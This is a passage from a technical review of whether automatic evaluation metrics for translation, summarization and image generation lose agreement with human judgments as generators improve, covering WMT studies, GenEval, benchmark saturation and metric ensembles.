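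The point about fresh votes is a good answer to the 20-point example, provided that the Arena does discard the earlier votes. It doesn't answer the complaint about data, because a company with more requests and votes can learn more about what visitors like. It also doesn't help if the public can't get the tested model. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, but the version Meta had released ranked only around 30th when it was listed later. The operators then tightened their rules.

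The episode also suggests that replacing metrics with people doesn't stop developers from tuning their systems to the ranking. They can't consult human voters as freely as they can run COMET on their own computers, but with enough votes they can still learn to produce what voters prefer.

### How quickly tests wear out

The case for renewing tests rests largely on *saturation*, which occurs when the best systems score too close together for a test to tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29.

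They compare the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, and ask how large the gap is relative to the uncertainty of the scores:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the gap}}$$

S is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high, and at least 0.9 as very high.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error for a test with n questions as if it had only √n, because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would look far less saturated than the rest. If a test has 1,000 questions, and the best model gets 90% right and the fifth best 88%, their formula gives a standard error of 7.9 points and an S of 0.94, which is very high. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an S of 0.13, which is low.

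Switching to the ordinary formula left the benchmarks in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore depends heavily on a debatable choice of formula, while the ranking of the benchmarks depends on it less.

Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference that isn't statistically significant. But in a regression that included many properties at once, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older and smaller tests more saturated. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

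### Why a new test doesn't repair a metric

Saturation and drift are separate problems. A multiple-choice exam can saturate even if its answer key is perfect, and a metric can give systems widely different scores but rank them in the wrong order. The study of 60 benchmarks measures only how far apart the scores are.

Suppose people would rate translator A one point above translator B, but the metric overrates B by two points because of its style. B then leads by one point on the old test, and will lead by about one point on a new test of the same kind, however long. A harder test can help if it widens the true gap. If A is three points better on difficult texts, it wins by one point, provided the metric still overrates B by only two. But a metric may well make larger errors on texts unlike those it was trained on.

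At WMT in 2025, for example, the texts were new and deliberately difficult, yet AutoRank still overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT. The metrics also gave conflicting scores. Kocmi and colleagues sorted each paragraph's translations into ten equal groups by score, once for each metric. In 24% of about 370,000 cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six groups apart.

The image leaderboard of Wang and colleagues renews its tests about as thoroughly as a leaderboard can. A program builds new prompts from about a trillion possible combinations of subjects, settings and constraints, so developers can't prepare for particular ones. But the same three models judge every round. If one of them scores a certain look too highly, a generator with that look will benefit on every new prompt, and developers can train their generators to produce it.

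Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, also try to renew the measures. They collected prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator from social media, along with people's comments on the results. Users often complained that an edit had changed someone's face or shifted the colors of a picture, so the team built measures for these faults. The method mostly requires computing, plus a manual check of the final prompts. It can catch a new kind of error soon after people notice it, but someone still has to test whether each new measure agrees with people's judgments.

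## Does agreement with people fall as generators improve?

Researchers disagree about whether fixed metrics drift, meaning that they agree less and less with human raters as generators change. Metrics often do badly on the best systems, but this may only be because those systems are close in quality. To show drift, a study has to find that a metric makes larger errors on newer generators than on older ones that were equally close in quality.

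### BLEU from 2005 to 2016

In 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared seven Arabic–English translation entries. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) suggest that BLEU misjudged this entry because it was produced differently from the others. The other six were all statistical systems of one type, trained on the same data, and most of their developers had tuned them to score well on BLEU. To produce the top-ranked entry, English speakers chose among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result.

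The judges rated how much of the meaning each entry kept. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in these ratings among the six similar systems, but only 14% once the edited entry was included. The edited entry lost BLEU points for using good synonyms. In one sentence, it had "will not attend" and "interfering" where a reference had "would boycott" and "meddling".

Callison-Burch and colleagues then tested the reverse case by comparing Systran, an old-fashioned system that translated by handwritten rules, with two statistical systems on French–English. They trained one of the statistical systems on only 1/64 of the available data, so that its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and found Systran far better than its BLEU score implied. BLEU had underrated a system that was unusual but not more advanced. The researchers concluded that BLEU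 is suitable for comparing similar systems and for tracking changes to a single one.

The same paper contains a reason to expect BLEU to become *more* accurate as generators improve. BLEU doesn't check the order of the pieces that match a reference. If an output has k words and b matching two-word runs, it can be cut wherever a run fails to match, and the pieces can be arranged in (k − b)! ways without lowering the score. An 18-word output with 10 matching runs has 8!, or 40,320, such versions, most of them nonsense. With 15 matching runs, it has only 3!, or 6. BLEU should therefore give good and bad sentences the same score less often as outputs get closer to the reference, though this doesn't help with a generator that improves by using words that differ from the reference.

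*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. Ten of the papers reported results from successive years of WMT, so they show how BLEU's agreement with people changed over a decade on the same two tasks.

| Year | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
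| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

For German–English, the average correlation rose from 0.39 in the first five years to 0.83 in the last five. For English–German, the correlations varied widely from year to year, but their average also rose, from 0.25 to 0.52. Drift would have made both averages fall. WMT switched from Spearman's rank correlation to Pearson's in 2014, so the later figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but both directions had already reached their highest values in 2013.

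Mathur and colleagues offer a likely explanation. The early competitions included strong rule-based systems like Systran, which tend to get low BLEU scores. By 2016 few of these remained, and human raters judged most of those worse than the statistical systems. In their account, BLEU agreed better with people because the competing systems had become more alike, and a new technology could undo the gain. Reiter warned in 2018 that nobody knew whether BLEU was fair to neural networks, which were then taking over translation.

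### The best systems at WMT 2019

A year later, in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) reported what looked like a serious failure. They had human ratings for 233 systems across 18 language pairs. For each pair, they computed every metric's correlation with the ratings over all systems, then repeatedly dropped the worst systems and recomputed it until only the best four were left.

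BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 over all 22 English–German systems, below 0.5 over the top ten, and negative over the top six or four, where higher BLEU scores tended to go with lower human ratings. As the comparison narrowed to the top systems, the correlations for BLEU and the other older metrics fell towards zero or below in seven of the 18 language pairs: English–German, German–English, German–French, English–Kazakh, Lithuanian–English, Russian–English and Chinese–English.

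Most of the newer metrics declined in the same way. The exception was BERTr, which compares words by their embeddings and whose correlation stayed positive wherever it was tested. Some referenceless metrics did better on the top systems than on all systems together. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

They also cautioned that correlations get noisier as the number of systems shrinks, and that several language pairs showed no strong decline. The English–Chinese correlations rose as the weaker systems were removed.

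Part of any such decline comes from the method, because removing the worst systems narrows the spread of quality, which lowers the correlation. Suppose a metric is equally accurate on good and bad systems and has a correlation of 0.90 over a large field whose quality follows a bell curve. Among the top 18% of that field (the same share as 4 of 22 systems), its expected correlation is only about 0.69. Correlation can therefore drop a lot without any drift, but this effect doesn't explain a negative correlation.

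### The reply by Mathur and colleagues

Mathur and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in 2020. If metrics fail on high-quality translation, their correlation with human judgments should decline most where the best systems are nearly as good as human translators. WMT's organizers had identified four such language pairs. As Mathur and colleagues narrowed the comparison to the top systems, the correlation fell for German–English and English–German, but it stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human level.

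They then replaced the shrinking group with a *rolling window* of fixed size. The first window holds the worst four (or eight) systems. Each later window drops its worst system and adds the next better one, until the window reaches the best system. If metrics are less reliable on strong systems, the correlation should fall as the window moves up.

Agreement with people did not consistently rise or fall as generators improved. In the German–English windows of four systems, BLEU's correlation with the raters was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two windows differ by only one system. ESIM, a trained neural metric, showed the opposite pattern. Larger windows gave steadier results but still no trend with system quality.

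The instability is what one would expect from such small groups. Suppose that a metric's true correlation is 0.8. By a standard approximation, which is rough for very small groups, 95% of measured correlations would fall in these ranges:

| Systems in the sample | Range of measured correlations |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 22 | 0.57 to 0.91 |

With only four systems, even a good metric can correlate negatively with human scores by chance. Most language pairs at WMT had only 10 to 15 systems in total, and Mathur and colleagues concluded that this was too few to tell whether metrics get worse as quality rises.

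### How outliers inflate the starting point

Outliers had also inflated the high correlations over all systems, from which the decline started, as generator E did in the invented example near the beginning. Mathur and colleagues wanted a fixed rule for removing such outliers, based only on the human scores. They measure a system's distance from the median score and divide it by

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median of } |s - \text{median}(s)|$$

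where s stands for the systems' human scores. They drop any system for which the result is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

In the earlier example, the human scores were 84, 82, 80, 78 and 56. The median is 80, and the distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 24. The median of those distances is 2, which gives a scaled MAD of 2.97. E is 24/2.97 = 8.1 MADs below the median and is excluded as an outlier, while A is only 1.3 above it. The usual method, based on the mean and the standard deviation, would have kept E, because E's extreme score lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation, leaving E only about two standard deviations below the mean.

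The table shows what this rule does to the correlations of BLEU and ESIM at WMT 2019.

| Language pair | Systems before and after | BLEU before and after | ESIM before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Kazakh | 11, 9 | 0.85, 0.58 | 0.98, 0.90 |
| English–German | 22, 20 | 0.97, 0.81 | 0.99, 0.93 |
| Chinese–English | 15, 13 | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.99, 0.96 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11, 10 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.99 |
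| Gujarati–English | 11, 10 | 0.83, 0.97 | 0.88, 0.99 |

In the first three rows, removing outliers reduces BLEU's agreement with people more than ESIM's, so the outliers had hidden much of the newer metric's advantage. Removing outliers can also make a metric look better than it is. Most metrics scored the Gujarati–English outlier too high, and removing that system also removes this real error from the result.

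The 2019 finding still holds in part, because metrics are weak at separating systems of similar quality. Mathur and colleagues found this weakness among mediocre and poor systems as well as among the best. They also compared systems in pairs. When the difference in BLEU wasn't statistically significant, raters clearly preferred one system in half of the pairs. When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to 3 points, raters saw no significant difference in more than half. When the difference was 3 to 5 points, raters judged about a quarter of the pairs to be similar in quality.

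The reply does not show that metrics are as accurate on strong systems as on weak ones, because a sample this small could hide a moderate decline. Mathur and colleagues do mention a study by Fomicheva and Specia (2019) that found the opposite of drift for single sentences, with metrics better at distinguishing among good translations than among bad ones.

### Translations by large language models

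General-purpose language models then began to outdo specialized translation systems. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 metrics on translations from WMT 2024, many of them by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Professional translators and trained raters marked the errors in three language pairs. Each metric's final score is its average accuracy at the system and segment levels across the three pairs.

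This is a useful test of drift because two older metrics, COMET-22 and BLEURT-20, were trained on translations made years before these language models existed. COMET-22 was trained mainly on human ratings from WMT 2017 to 2019, and BLEURT-20 on ratings from 2015 to 2019.

| Metric | Score at WMT 2024 |
|---|---|
| MetaMetrics-MT (best) | 0.725 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.686 |
| chrF | 0.608 |
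| BLEU | 0.589 |
| Baseline that reads only the source text | 0.513 |

The last row shows the level a metric can reach without looking at the translation. COMET-22 and BLEURT-20 beat that level by more than four fifths as much as the best metric did, although their training data was at least five years old. BLEURT's developers had worried in 2020 that a metric trained on old systems might fail on new ones, but this evidence suggests the loss was modest. Freitag and colleagues found that neural metrics trained on human ratings still work well on translations by language models.

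The result is less reassuring for the top of a leaderboard. In English–German, the worst system had 13.5 error points per segment and the next worst had 5.1, while the top six entries had between 1.6 and 1.8. A metric can get many of the comparisons right without separating those six. Using ratings from the same year, Pombal's team found that MetricX was much less accurate when it compared one strong system with only its three strongest rivals.

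The organizers also had people rate only the systems with the best automatic scores, so the test couldn't reveal a good generator with a low automatic score. In 2024, WMT switched from Pearson's correlation to pairwise accuracy, so these scores can't be compared directly with those from 2019.

Microsoft's ratings, described earlier, allow a rough comparison over time. On the pairs of systems from 2022 and 2023, accuracy was lower than on the whole collection by 9 points for BLEU and 7 points for the 2020 COMET model. But it was also 6 points lower for xCOMET, a much newer metric. The recent pairs were probably just harder to tell apart, and at most 3 points of BLEU's drop and 1 point of COMET's could be due to the metrics' age.

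### GPT-3's news summaries

Summarization is the clearest case of a new kind of generator making the established metrics unreliable. Until 2022, developers trained the leading systems on large collections of articles with human summaries. GPT-3 could instead summarize an article when a user asked it to.

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared GPT-3 with BRIO, the best conventionally trained model, and T0, an instruction-following model that had also been trained on the standard summaries. So that no model had seen the articles in training, they collected 100 new ones from CNN and 100 from the BBC. For each article, three crowdworkers read all three summaries and picked the best and the worst. They were given no definition of quality and were told only to think of what they would like to see while browsing the web.

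The readers strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though these scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower on average than the earlier models' summaries. Researchers had known that small differences in ROUGE mean little, but they had regarded a gap of 5 points or more as a fairly safe sign of better quality.

The likely cause is that models trained on human summaries learn to imitate the style of those summaries, which raises their ROUGE scores. CNN's standard summaries copy many sentences and details from the article. BRIO followed this style when it summarized a story on mortgage rates, opening with the exact average rate for the week, while GPT-3 wrote that rates had fallen slightly but were still well above last year's. GPT-3's summaries contained fewer names and figures and covered more of the article.

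Several metrics that don't use references also failed, including some that check a summary's facts by generating questions about it, so imitation of the reference can't fully explain the failures. But *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023) tested a later evaluator, built on a language model, on summaries from the same three systems. It agreed with people's preferences, while ROUGE and another metric, BARTScore, rated GPT-3 low.

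This is a single change from one kind of generator to another, and the study compared only three systems. It resembles the Arabic–English case of 2005, in which BLEU underrated the entry that worked differently from the others. We can't tell from either case whether a metric would get steadily worse if generators of one kind kept improving.

### A 2026 study of chatbot answers

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean an answer's distance from one written by experts, not a fall in a metric's agreement with people as generators improve. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 47 people rated the answers of ten chatbots to 62 questions, which ranged from mathematics to professional knowledge. They judged how faithfully each answer preserved the content of the expert one on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 29,140 ratings.

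Automatic measures of text similarity explained less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings (r = 0.13), and answers more similar to the expert's got slightly worse ratings. People's ratings of Claude and ChatGPT differed by 33.5 percentage points, while the similarity scores differed by only 1.2 points. A statistical model that combined several measures of wording, meaning and length predicted the ratings less accurately than guessing the average every time.

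The finding is further evidence that similarity to a single reference poorly predicts what people think of an open-ended answer. It can't show whether agreement with people falls as generators improve, because the study covers only one generation of chatbots.

The ratings are also strangely low. Eight of the ten chatbots averaged below 2 out of 5, while random ratings would average 3. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer could get a low rating for differing from the expert's. Participants rated the answers with the chatbots' names removed, but they had collected those answers from the chatbots' websites themselves, so some may have recognized the source.

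### GenEval and three years of image generators

The most direct measurement of drift comes from image generators rather than text generators. GenEval, a popular test from 2023, checks whether an image generator follows simple instructions about objects, colors, numbers and positions. It has 553 prompts, including one for a dining table. An object-detection program looks for the requested objects in each image, a second model identifies their colors, and a formula compares their positions. When GenEval came out, its results matched people's judgments on 83% of the images in its developers' test.

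*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the result was decided by majority vote. Six of the generators also produced a second set of images from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, bringing the total to 23,226 judgments.

The table shows the share of images that GenEval and people accepted with the original prompts, in percent. The last column is explained below.

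| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval with constant error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 55.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 70.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.0 |

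GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores for the two oldest generators. It scored every later generator lower than people did, and the gap was 17.7 points for Gemini, the newest. That gap is much larger than the gains of 2 or 3 points that papers on image generation often report on GenEval.

Kamath and colleagues blame GenEval's object detector. Its training data is MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs that the captioning leaderboard also uses. Those photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognized a table drawn in 2022 by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistook one drawn in 2025 by Bagel for a bench, so GenEval marked the Bagel image as wrong. Newer generators produce a wider range of images, and more of these look unlike anything in the detector's training data.

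GenEval still ranks the eight generators fairly well. Its scores correlate with people's at 0.98, and it puts 25 of the 28 pairs in the same order as people do. Errors can change the ranking only when they affect some generators' scores more than others'. For example, people's acceptance rate was 5.4 points higher for Gemini's images than for Bagel's, but GenEval scored Bagel 3.4 points higher.

With the longer prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from each of the four strongest generators, which is practically a tie, but GenEval's scores for them ranged from 79.6 to 87.2. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the test had been saturated for over a year without anyone noticing, because the detector's mistakes made it look as if generators still had room to improve.

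### How much of GenEval's error is drift

The growing gap between GenEval and people is weaker evidence of drift than it seems. Suppose that GenEval always accepts 87% of the images that people consider correct and 14% of those they consider wrong. If people accept 42.5% of a generator's images, GenEval's score will be

$$0.87 \times 42.5 + 0.14 \times 57.5 = 45.0$$

If people accept 93.1%, it will be

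$$0.87 \times 93.1 + 0.14 \times 6.9 = 82.0$$

GenEval would overrate the weak generator by 2.5 points and underrate the strong one by 11.1, although it is equally accurate on both. A weak generator produces many wrong images, and those that GenEval accepts by mistake outnumber the correct ones it rejects. A strong generator produces few wrong images, so there are almost no mistaken acceptances to offset the mistaken rejections.

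The last column of the table applies this formula to all eight generators. Its two rates were fitted to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Qwen-Image, but the formula also comes within 2 points of GenEval's actual score for four of the other six. GenEval scored the remaining two, Flux and Gemini, 4.5 and 6.6 points lower than the formula predicts. These gaps suggest that the detector has particular trouble with some newer images, but the trouble seems to depend on a generator's style at least as much as on its date, since Flux is older than Bagel and Qwen-Image, which fit the formula well.

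A second experiment by Kamath and colleagues avoids this problem. They tested VQAScore, which uses a model that can answer questions about pictures. The score is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. For each generator, they measured AUROC, which is how often a correct image gets a higher score than an incorrect one. AUROC is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect scoring, and it doesn't depend on how many of the images are correct.

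VQAScore was run with three models from one family, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each model did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. This is the pattern expected from drift, and the best evidence of drift in any of these studies.

The decline could also have occurred because better generators make subtler mistakes. If a prompt asks for seven flamingos, an image with six is harder to catch than one with none, so a judge's accuracy could fall even if the new style of image had no effect on it. The results for the weakest generators are also uncertain, because they produced very few correct images. People accepted only 2.5% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

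### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 harder prompts, such as one for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Each prompt consists of 3 to 10 *atoms*, which are single objects, attributes, numbers or relations, and an image counts as correct only if it gets every atom right. People judged the best generator's images correct for 35.8% of the prompts.

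For scoring, they propose Soft-TIFA. It asks a picture-reading model one question per atom and records the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Take the prompt "a blue sheep playing with three pigs", which has five atoms, and suppose that an image shows only two pigs. The model might give probabilities of 0.98 for "blue", "sheep" and "pigs", 0.95 for "playing with" and 0.05 for "three". The ordinary average is 0.79, which reflects that most of the image is right. To judge the image as a whole, Soft-TIFA uses the geometric mean, which one bad atom pulls down much further:

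$$(0.98^3 \times 0.95 \times 0.05)^{1/5} \approx 0.54$$

On GenEval 2, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 94.5%, against 92.4% for VQAScore with the same underlying model. The lead is small, but Soft-TIFA's accuracy also fell less than VQAScore's on generators newer than the underlying model. Kamath and colleagues think this may be because, with unfamiliar images, simple questions about one atom are easier to answer than one question about the whole prompt. They add that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period.

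Its scores are also better for ranking generators than for estimating how often they succeed. It ordered 26 of the 28 pairs of generators as people did, but it gave Gemini 44.6, while people accepted 31.0% of Gemini's images.

### A study that would settle the question

No study has yet compared old and new generators under equal conditions. Reiter's figures come from years with different mixes of systems, Ma and colleagues changed the number of systems and their spread together, and WMT has changed its rating methods repeatedly. A fair test would take equal numbers of systems from two periods, say 2019 and 2026, with human scores equally spread out in both groups. The same raters would score all the translations with one protocol, without knowing which period a system came from. Running the same versions of BLEU and COMET on both groups would then show whether their agreement with the raters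 differs.

A study needs about 98 systems per period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.8 to 0.6. WMT could roughly reach that number by pooling eight language pairs with 15 systems each. Rating both periods would take about 2,000 hours at the pace of WMT's 2025 raters, close to what that year's competition needed.

A third group of current systems that use 2019 technology would help separate the effect of higher quality from the effect of a new kind of generator. The researchers should also exclude systems built using one of the tested metrics, or analyze them separately.

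The hardest part is finding texts that are fair to systems from both periods. If all the systems translate the 2019 test set, the newer ones may have seen it and its references in training. If they translate new texts, the researchers have to run the old systems again, and many of those no longer work. Openly released models are the exception, so a study that starts now could at least save today's systems for a comparison in a few years.

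## Do updated and combined metrics hold up on new generators?

When a leaderboard changes its metric, the new metric must work on generators that nobody has rated yet. The Billboard's hold-out test, which uses generators from a single period, doesn't check this. A better test is to fit or choose the metric on ratings up to a certain year and then use it to score the next year's systems.

### Combinations fitted before 2025 and tested on 2025 systems

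*Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026) starts with more than a dozen translation metrics, including BLEURT, COMET, xCOMET, several versions each of BLEU and MetricX, and GEMBA, which prompts a language model to mark a translation's errors. Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues fitted combinations of these metrics to human ratings from WMT 2021 to 2024, for translations from English into Czech, Chinese, Japanese and Ukrainian. They then tested the combinations on the WMT 2025 systems, some of which, such as GPT-4.1, were newer than any system in the training data.

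They compared three main ways of combining the scores. The first is an ordinary linear fit, which can give each metric any weight, positive or negative. The second is also a weighted sum, but with each weight limited to between 0 and 1. The third is a small neural network, in which the importance of one metric can depend on the scores from the others.

Their system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy, or SPA. For each pair of systems, let p_human be how confident the human ratings make us that the first system is better, from 0 to 1, and let p_metric be the same for the metric's scores. Then

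$$\text{SPA} = \text{average over all pairs of } \left(1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|\right)$$

To calculate confidence, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual passages many times and counts how often the real lead is larger than the shuffled one. If human scores give 99% confidence that system A is better and the metric's scores give 80%, the metric gets 0.81 for the pair. If the figures are 55% and 45%, it gets 0.90, although plain pairwise accuracy would count the pair as an error.

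At the segment level, they measured how often an evaluator agreed with people about which of two translations of a passage was better, or that the two were tied. The table shows averages over the four language pairs.

| Evaluator | System level (SPA) | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.851 | 0.559 |
| Neural combination | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| GEMBA alone | 0.768 | 0.352 |
| Linear combination, weights from 0 to 1 | 0.756 | 0.567 |
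| COMET alone | 0.633 | 0.562 |
| Linear combination, any weights | 0.373 | 0.481 |

(For Gemini, the figures for the four language pairs actually average 0.846 and 0.555, slightly less than the averages that Zhang and colleagues print. This doesn't change the order.)

The neural combination carried over to the new systems. It beat COMET, its best component at the segment level, by 0.014 and GEMBA, its best component at the system level, by 0.019, even though Zhang and colleagues picked those two using the metrics' 2025 results. But these gains are small, and there are no margins of error.

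Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly better at ranking systems, so a leaderboard would have gained more from adopting this new judge than from combining the older metrics well. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also competed as a translator in 2025, and people placed it in the winning group for most language pairs. If it favors its own translations, that bias would have done little to reduce its accuracy that year, because people also ranked those translations near the top. The bias could reduce accuracy more once a better translator arrives.

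Zhang and colleagues also tested their combinations on 11 language pairs absent from the training data. The neural combination averaged 0.794, about the same as before. It scored 0.705 on English–Egyptian Arabic, where the trained metrics had preferred the wrong dialect, while the restricted linear combination scored 0.420. The neural combination scored only 0.510 on English–Maasai.

### Why the unrestricted linear fit failed

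An SPA of 0.373 is worse than giving every pair even odds, which would earn at least 0.5, so the ordinary linear fit must have put many pairs in the wrong order. A likely cause is that many of the metrics are near-duplicates. Suppose that two versions of MetricX almost always agree on the old systems. A fit that gives the first a weight of 4 and the second a weight of −3 then predicts the old ratings about as well as one that gives the first a weight of 1 and ignores the second. The difference appears when the two versions diverge on new systems:

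| | First version | Second version | 4 × first − 3 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system A | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| New system B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both versions score A higher than B, but the combination scores B higher. This can't happen when all the weights are positive, which would explain why the restricted linear combination did so much better. Zhang and colleagues don't report the weights of the unrestricted fit, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

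The result is therefore weak evidence about the Billboard's ensemble, although that is a linear fit too. The Billboard penalizes large weights, and weights of 4 and −3 on two near-duplicate metrics would incur seven times the penalty of a single weight of 1, so the server, which keeps only three metrics, would drop one of the two. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a sparse fit, so nobody knows how one would have done on the 2025 systems. The closest version they tested limits weights to between 0 and 1.

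That version closely resembles MetaMetrics-MT, which Anugraha and colleagues entered at WMT in 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, MetaMetrics-MT gives each metric a fixed weight, usually a different one for each language pair, and chooses the weights that best match human scores. It came first among the metrics that year, so a combination tuned on older ratings has won on new systems at least once. A year later, the similar combination in Zhang's study scored slightly below GEMBA, one of the metrics it combined. The comparison is a little unfair to the method because Zhang and colleagues left out the largest metrics so that everything would run on ordinary hardware.

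### Weights that depend on the sentence

Zhang and colleagues suspected that different metrics are reliable for different kinds of text. For the "dynamic" part of the method, they therefore turned each source sentence into an embedding, grouped similar sentences into six clusters, and fitted a separate combination of metrics for each cluster.

The clusters differed mainly in length and subject. The shortest texts came from online shops and social media and were typically seven words or word pieces long. For these, both the restricted linear combination and the neural one relied most on BLEU. For news they relied most on MetricX, and for long literary passages on COMET.

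Using these differences didn't help, though they look sensible. With clusters, the neural combination's SPA went from 0.787 to 0.782 and its segment-level score from 0.576 to 0.573. The two linear combinations got worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the neural network already learns the same patterns without clusters. This is possible, but it could only learn them indirectly, because its input is the metrics' scores and not the sentence. Splitting the data also leaves fewer ratings for fitting each combination, which should hurt an unstable method most.

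One variant lets the weights change gradually between clusters. It raised the SPA of the unrestricted linear fit from 0.373 to 0.670, and Zhang and colleagues credit the gradual weights. But this variant also penalizes large weights, and the penalty alone might account for much of the improvement. A run with the penalty but no clusters would have separated the two effects.

### What combining can gain when metrics agree with each other

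In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022), Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues argued that combining metrics gains little because most of them measure the same thing. They collected about 270,000 scores from nine datasets covering summaries, translations, image descriptions and dialogue. For each input, they ranked the systems by two measures and computed the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

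| Rankings compared | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| Two human criteria, such as readability and accuracy | 16% |
| Two automatic metrics | 20% |
| A human criterion and an automatic metric | 35% |

Colombo and colleagues then trained a model to predict human ratings from all the available metrics. Its rank correlation with the real ratings rarely exceeded 0.4, so it rarely put more than about 70% of pairs in the right order. People's ratings on other criteria predicted a rating on one criterion much better, and adding the automatic metrics to those ratings didn't noticeably improve the predictions. When the researchers added the metrics in order of release date, the predictions improved only slightly over the years.

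The formula given earlier for averaging two metrics shows why this limits an ensemble. If m metrics each have a correlation of r with people and of ρ with each other, their average has a correlation with people of

$$r\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

However many metrics one adds, this can't exceed r/√ρ. Take metrics that each correlate with people at 0.40:

| Correlation between the metrics | 2 metrics | 10 metrics | Upper limit |
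|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

When the metrics are similar, averaging even an unlimited number of them adds only 0.05. Averaging removes the errors that differ from metric to metric but leaves the ones they share, so if all the metrics overrate the same new generator, their average will too.

Colombo and colleagues therefore recommend that developers aim for metrics that agree with human judgments and also differ from existing metrics. We can't use their data to judge how close we are to the limit today, because it includes BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and similar metrics but not COMET or LLM judges. The newer results suggest that mixing different kinds of evaluator helps somewhat. In Zhang's study, COMET did well on single passages, GEMBA did well on whole systems, and the neural combination did well on both. *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation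 Task* likewise reports that an ensemble can improve results if its developers choose the members cleverly. That team worked with older neural metrics and several kinds of language model.

### Better on whole systems, worse on single passages

The 2025 WMT evaluation competition produced the same split between levels. Lavie and colleagues found that large language models did well as judges at the system level, but the organizers' reference-based baseline metrics beat them at the segment level. The wide range of languages remained a major difficulty for every kind of evaluator.

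The split can arise because random errors largely cancel out in a system's average, but a consistent bias for or against one system doesn't. The table compares two invented evaluators on a test of 500 passages.

| | Random error per passage | Bias per system | Error in a system's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 15 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reference-based metric | 8 | 3 | 3.0 |

The last column is the square root of (random error² / 500 + bias²). The judge's random errors are almost twice as large as the metric's, so it does worse on single passages, but its system averages are far more accurate. Nobody has shown that real judges and metrics differ in exactly this way, though the pattern fits the earlier finding that reference-based metrics favor some styles of output over others.

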